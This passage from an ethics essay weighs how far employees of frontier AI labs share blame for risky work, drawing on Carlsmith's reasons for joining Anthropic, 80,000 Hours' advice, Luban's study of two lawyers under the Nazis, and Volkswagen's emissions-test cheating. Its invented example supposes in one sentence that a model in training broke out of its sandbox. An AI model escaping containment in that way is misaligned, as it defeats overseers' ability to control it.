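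Commonness does give the person doing the blaming a reason for some modesty. Someone who would have taken the same job for the same reasons is in a poor position to sneer, even if what she says is true. Commonness also counts against calling lab staff evil. Thomas originally objected to that label, and he seems to be right on that narrower point.

### Joining in order to reduce the harm

Thomas's own defense was a justification, since he thinks his work lowers the risk. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a much longer argument of this kind. He was leaving Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker where he had spent years studying AI risk, to help Anthropic write the document that sets out what its model Claude should value and how it should behave.

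Much of what Carlsmith wrote could have come from an opponent of Anthropic. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits. He believes that Anthropic might itself cause the catastrophe or play an important part in it, that no developer has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He doesn't think better medicine and faster growth currently justify the danger. The only viable reason he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway.

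His case for joining runs roughly as follows:

1. Frontier companies can do some useful things that outsiders can't do as well, such as safety research on the strongest models and credible warnings about what those models do.
2. Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things.
3. The good they do outweighs Anthropic's contribution to the race between companies, though he is less sure of this than he would like.
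4. Even if Anthropic does more harm than good overall, his own work there could still do more good than harm.

Step 4 justifies the job by what the employee herself does, so few of her colleagues can use the same justification. Someone who helps decide how Claude should behave can argue that her work helps reduce the danger, whatever the rest of the company does. An engineer who makes the next model larger can't argue this and has to rely on step 3, which Carlsmith doubts.

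People who doubt that the dangerous work is necessary can also dispute step 3. Newport, a computer scientist, does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He blames the companies for racing to build one hazardous type of agent, which works for days without supervision and has access to hacking tools. He thinks they could stop building it tomorrow with almost no effect on their projected revenue. If he is right, the good that Anthropic does doesn't depend on its most dangerous work, so an employee who does that work can't use the rest of what the company does as an excuse.

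Carlsmith considers how the job could distort his views. He plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company, and to arrange his finances so he can afford to leave. He negotiated terms under which Anthropic must approve only what he publishes about his work there, and he says losing the ability to write publicly would be a strong reason to leave. However, he decided to accept equity for now. A reader objected that someone whose work may show a model to be unsafe should not stand to lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith replied that the conflict is real, but that he also gives weight to what the money could do for causes he would donate to and for his own security and family.

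Like Mei's list, his statement records what he thought before the company had paid him, though his candour does not prove that he is right. He declined to promise that his views would not move towards his colleagues', which is sensible, since they may know things he doesn't.

### Which jobs the argument covers

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours also makes the answer depend on the job. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially rewritten in August 2024) recommends considering roles in safety research, governance and information security, and ranks some of them among the most valuable jobs anywhere. It advises readers to avoid nearly all other roles, including sales, communications, human resources and engineering that makes models more capable, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping them succeed. By this standard,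 most lab employees could use the justification only if they had scrutinised their company's leaders and come to trust them that much.

80,000 Hours also rejects the argument that someone else would do the work anyway. A company that offers a person a job presumably expects her to do it better than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, she will probably do more harm. The organisation adds that replaceability is usually too hard to estimate reliably, and that under common-sense morality people should not do harmful work themselves even if someone else would do it. It advises anyone who does join to keep friends outside the company, to notice if her role becomes one she would have turned down, and to stay financially and psychologically ready to leave.

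80,000 Hours, which gives this advice, is worried about AI and wants some of its readers to work inside the labs. It discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president. The advice is still fairly demanding, and an employee can test her own case against it. If she joined to do security work and now spends her days making training runs faster, her original reason for joining no longer applies to her work.

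### Two lawyers who stayed

People who stay in a bad organisation to limit its harm have often deceived themselves. In *Complicity and Lesser Evils* (2021), Luban examines two German lawyers who stayed in office under the Third Reich. He insists he is not equating present-day governments with Hitler's, and no AI company is anything like that regime either. The cases are useful because they are extreme. If staying could be right even there, working for an organisation that does wrong is not always wrong in itself.

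Luban tests an argument by the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. She held that obedience in politics is support, whatever the person privately thinks, and that people who choose the lesser evil quickly forget that they chose evil. She thought they should go home instead, and argued that the Nazi regime would have collapsed if enough Germans had stayed home at the start.

Bernhard Lösener, a Nazi by conviction, was the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on Jewish matters. In 1935 he helped draft the Nuremberg Laws, which stripped German Jews of citizenship and banned them from marrying other Germans. He later said he had stayed to narrow the definition of who counted as a Jew, and Luban accepts that this probably spared many people. Helmuth James von Moltke, an opponent of the Nazis from the beginning, advised military intelligence on international law. He used the post to fight for prisoners'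 lives and against criminal orders. Once, after a meeting of about two dozen officials voted unanimously against him, he went over their heads and won. The regime executed him in 1945.

Both men therefore did good that they could not have done from home, and neither seems to have lost his principles in the way Arendt predicted. Luban concludes that her rule is too simple. But he also criticizes Lösener for counting people he had saved on paper, many of whom may not have survived, and for assuming without much evidence that a fanatic would have replaced him. Luban also asks what Lösener was doing during the rest of his ten years in the post, since he fought over definitions only intermittently.

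An employee who says she stays to make AI safer can ask herself the same question. Suppose she spends one day a week on safety and four making models more capable. The safety work might still outweigh the rest, but she has to count all five days to judge that, and she could easily remember only the safety work because she is proud of it.

Luban thinks staying is right only for people who keep resisting, and only while they have enough allies and latitude to achieve something. James Thomson, who resigned from the US government over the Vietnam War, described how officials kept quiet about one issue to preserve their influence for the next, and so never used it. By Luban's test, Alexander Turner had a reason to stay at Google DeepMind while he was campaigning against the Pentagon contract, but much less reason after Google signed it. A colleague who says she is saving her influence for a more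 important issue should be able to name it.

The cases of two lawyers can't show how often such attempts succeed. Luban chose them because both men could plausibly claim to have achieved a lesser evil, and much of what we know about Lösener comes from his own memoir and testimony. Their cases show that staying can be justified, but most people who give this reason for staying will have achieved less by it than either lawyer did.

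### A sincere mistake

An employee may sincerely but wrongly believe that staying reduces the harm, just as a doctor may prescribe penicillin without knowing that the patient is allergic to it. If the patient's records show no allergy, the doctor is not to blame for the reaction. Some philosophers would say that she acted rightly on her evidence, and others that she did wrong but has a complete excuse. If the records mention the allergy and she didn't read them, her ignorance is culpable. If she didn't read them because a drug company pays her for each prescription, her sincerity hardly excuses her.

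A lab employee's mistake can be of any of these kinds. To be fully excused, she would have to show that her belief was reasonable for someone with her knowledge and access, and that she would have given it up if the evidence had changed. Sincerity is not enough, because most people who stay in well-paid jobs sincerely believe that they should.

Her case is harder if she knew she might be wrong, because then she took a gamble. Suppose she thought, like Thomas, that there was a 25% chance her work was immensely harmful, and also thought that it did good otherwise. The gamble had a positive expected value only if the harm would be less than three times the good (0.75 × good > 0.25 × harm). If she had reason to think it would be, she is no more to blame if the harm occurs than if it doesn't. If she never compared the possible harm and good, she was reckless, even if everything turns out well.

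A favourable sum may not be enough either, because other people bear most of the risk. A surgeon who offers an operation with a 25% chance of disaster needs the patient's consent, even if the odds favour operating. Nobody has asked for the consent of the people AI might kill. An employee can reply that those people did not consent to a less careful company building AI either, and that refusing to act also imposes a risk on them. That reply has some force if another company would build it anyway and the employee's work makes the outcome safer, but not if the work only speeds up the race.

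Even an employee who is not to blame may have something to put right. One of Thomas's critics pointed to legal rules that make companies pay for harm from a defective product even when they followed every procedure. Those rules settle who should pay rather than who deserves blame, but by similar reasoning, a person whose honest mistake has endangered others should at least admit it, stop, and help repair the damage. Luban adds that even right choices can leave what the philosopher Bernard Williams called a "moral remainder", a loss that the good outcome doesn't cancel.

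### Misguided loyalty in court

A US court has heard several of these pleas from an engineer in another industry. James Liang joined Volkswagen in 1983. Around 2006 he and his colleagues found they couldn't design a diesel engine that met American emissions limits. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*, they wrote software that detected emissions tests, so that the cars would pass them but pollute on the road. Liang's task was to calibrate the software to detect the American tests. He moved to California in 2008 to help launch the cars, and later helped mislead regulators who had begun asking questions.

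Liang pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2016 and cooperated with investigators. At his sentencing in Detroit on 25 August 2017, his lawyer said that he had "blindly executed a crime because of a misguided loyalty to his employer", according to The Wall Street Journal's *VW Engineer Is Sentenced* (2017). The lawyer also argued that Liang was no mastermind and had followed orders to keep his job and support his family, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volkswagen engineer gets prison term and $200,000 fine in emissions-cheating case* (2017).

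Judge Sean Cox sentenced Liang, a former Volkswagen engineer, to 40 months in prison, two years of supervised release and a $200,000 fine. Prosecutors had asked for 36 months and a $20,000 fine. AutoRacing1's *Former VW engineer Liang sentenced to 40 months, $200,000 fine* has the fullest account of the judge's reasons. Cox called Liang a key enabler of the fraud who had been "too loyal" to Volkswagen, which was paying the rent on his five-bedroom house. He said Liang had not wanted to walk away from his income and his life in Southern California, "which would have been the right thing to do". Cox also wanted to send a message to other employees whose companies might ask them to break the law.

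Cox thus treated loyalty as part of Liang's wrongdoing, and comfort as a reason he could have resisted. This agrees with the view that having to give up a good salary is a weak excuse, because it means forgoing a gain. It was also hard to believe that Liang had acted "blindly" when his job was to make the software recognise a test.

Liang got less than the five-year maximum, but the Department of Justice attributes leniency only to his cooperation. We also can't measure the effect of his plea by comparing him with Oliver Schmidt, a more senior Volkswagen manager. Cox sentenced Schmidt to seven years that December (Davies, 2017, *A Volkswagen Executive Got a 7-Year Sentence*), but Schmidt had also admitted to violating clean-air law.

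The case has limited bearing on lab staff. Liang knew he was taking part in a fraud and admitted it was a crime, whereas most work at a frontier lab is legal and many of those who do it think it is right. He also gave up any complete defense by pleading guilty, so Cox was deciding only how much to punish him, and meant part of the sentence as a message to others. An AI engineer who hid test results from a regulator on her manager's orders would be in much the same position as Liang, but an engineer who openly trains a model that critics consider too dangerous would not be.

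### Four employees

In this invented example, Leila, Arjun, Hanna and Victor work at a frontier lab on a project that is wrong because it adds more to the risk of a catastrophe than its benefits can justify. On the fair opportunity account, they are not equally to blame.

Leila joined three months ago, straight from university, and keeps the computers running during training. She has heard that AI may be dangerous, but not that the model now in training broke out of its sandbox last month, because only the safety team saw that result. She has a good excuse for not knowing. She also contributes little, and Luban, following the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, holds that an accomplice's blame depends partly on the size of the contribution. But she can ask what the tests found. If she still has not asked after a year, her excuse will be much like that of a nurse who never learned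 to read drug labels.

Arjun thinks the project is wrong and wants to leave. His right to stay in the country depends on his job, his daughter is in medical treatment, and his family would be in danger in their home country. He has applied to nine other employers since the spring. He has the best excuse of the four, and while he is looking for another job it comes close to duress. But it covers only what his situation forces him to do. He has to keep a job, but he doesn't have to volunteer for the riskiest project or help hide a bad result. If another company offers to sponsor him at two-thirds of his present salary and he turns it down, he loses most of the excuse.

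Hanna works on making models more capable. She has said in public that there is a 30% chance that her work is seriously harmful, and that she does it because a less careful company would otherwise take the lead. She has savings and other offers. She can't plead that she was threatened or didn't know the risk, so her excuse depends on whether her justification, which we assume is mistaken, was a reasonable one to accept. She would have to show that she compared the good case with the bad one, that she has tested her view of the rival company against people who don't work for hers, and that some result would make her stop. Her openness counts in her favour because it exposes her reasoning to criticism. But if she has stated the same doubt for three years and never acted on it, we may suspect that she now states it instead of acting on it.

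Victor is the most to blame on the fair opportunity account. He has led a team for six years, has no dependants, and could sell $20 million in shares. He used to lie awake over the risks and now finds such worries naive. His excuse is that the job has corrupted his judgment. But last week he wrote a sharp memo about gaps in a competitor's safety plan, and his own team's plan has the same gaps, so he can evidently see the problem in other people's work. He also hires people like Leila, who take his calm as a sign that all is well, so he has helped to weaken their judgment as well as his own.

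Other theories of blame rank the four differently.

| | Fair opportunity | Talbert and Wolfendale: the attitude an act expresses | Rosen: knowingly acting against one's own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | Some blame, which grows the longer she doesn't ask | Little, unless she doesn't ask because she doesn't care | None, if it never struck her that she ought to ask |
| Arjun | Little while he is looking for a way out | Little, since he is plainly troubled about the people at risk | None if he thinks his family comes first, but some if he thinks he should leave anyway |
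| Hanna | Depends on whether her mistake was reasonable | Depends on whether she gives enough weight to other people's lives | None, if she sincerely thinks she is doing right |
| Victor | The most of the four | The most, if he has stopped caring about the danger | Probably none, unless he once silenced a doubt he knew he should pursue |

Gideon Rosen's theory almost reverses the order. Victor, who feels no conflict, may not be to blame at all, while Arjun could be to blame because he still has the conscience to think he should leave. Most people will find that hard to accept. Rosen could answer that it seems unfair only because we assume Victor knew better, and that if he never did, he never chose to do wrong. But Victor lay awake in his first year. At some point he stopped asking, and unless he was sincerely persuaded by then, Rosen's own theory would blame him for stopping. Doris and Murphy,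 who think that lasting pressure can leave soldiers unable to recognise wrongdoing, might be more lenient with Victor, though that claim is much harder to support for an office than for a war.

The other two theories disagree about Hanna if she gave the lives at risk as much weight as anyone could ask, but misjudged the rival company because she never spoke to anyone who worked there. Talbert and Wolfendale would find little to blame her for, because her attitude is beyond reproach. On the fair opportunity account, she is partly to blame because she could have called someone at the company.

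In Victor's case, the two theories disagree only if his memo is misleading. Suppose that researchers paid him to find the flaws in his own team's plan and he honestly could not, although he had found such flaws easily six years earlier. The fair opportunity account would have to excuse much of what he does now and trace the rest of his blame to the years when he could still see them. Talbert and Wolfendale would ask whether he had misjudged the danger or stopped caring about it. If he had stopped caring, they would blame him as much as before.
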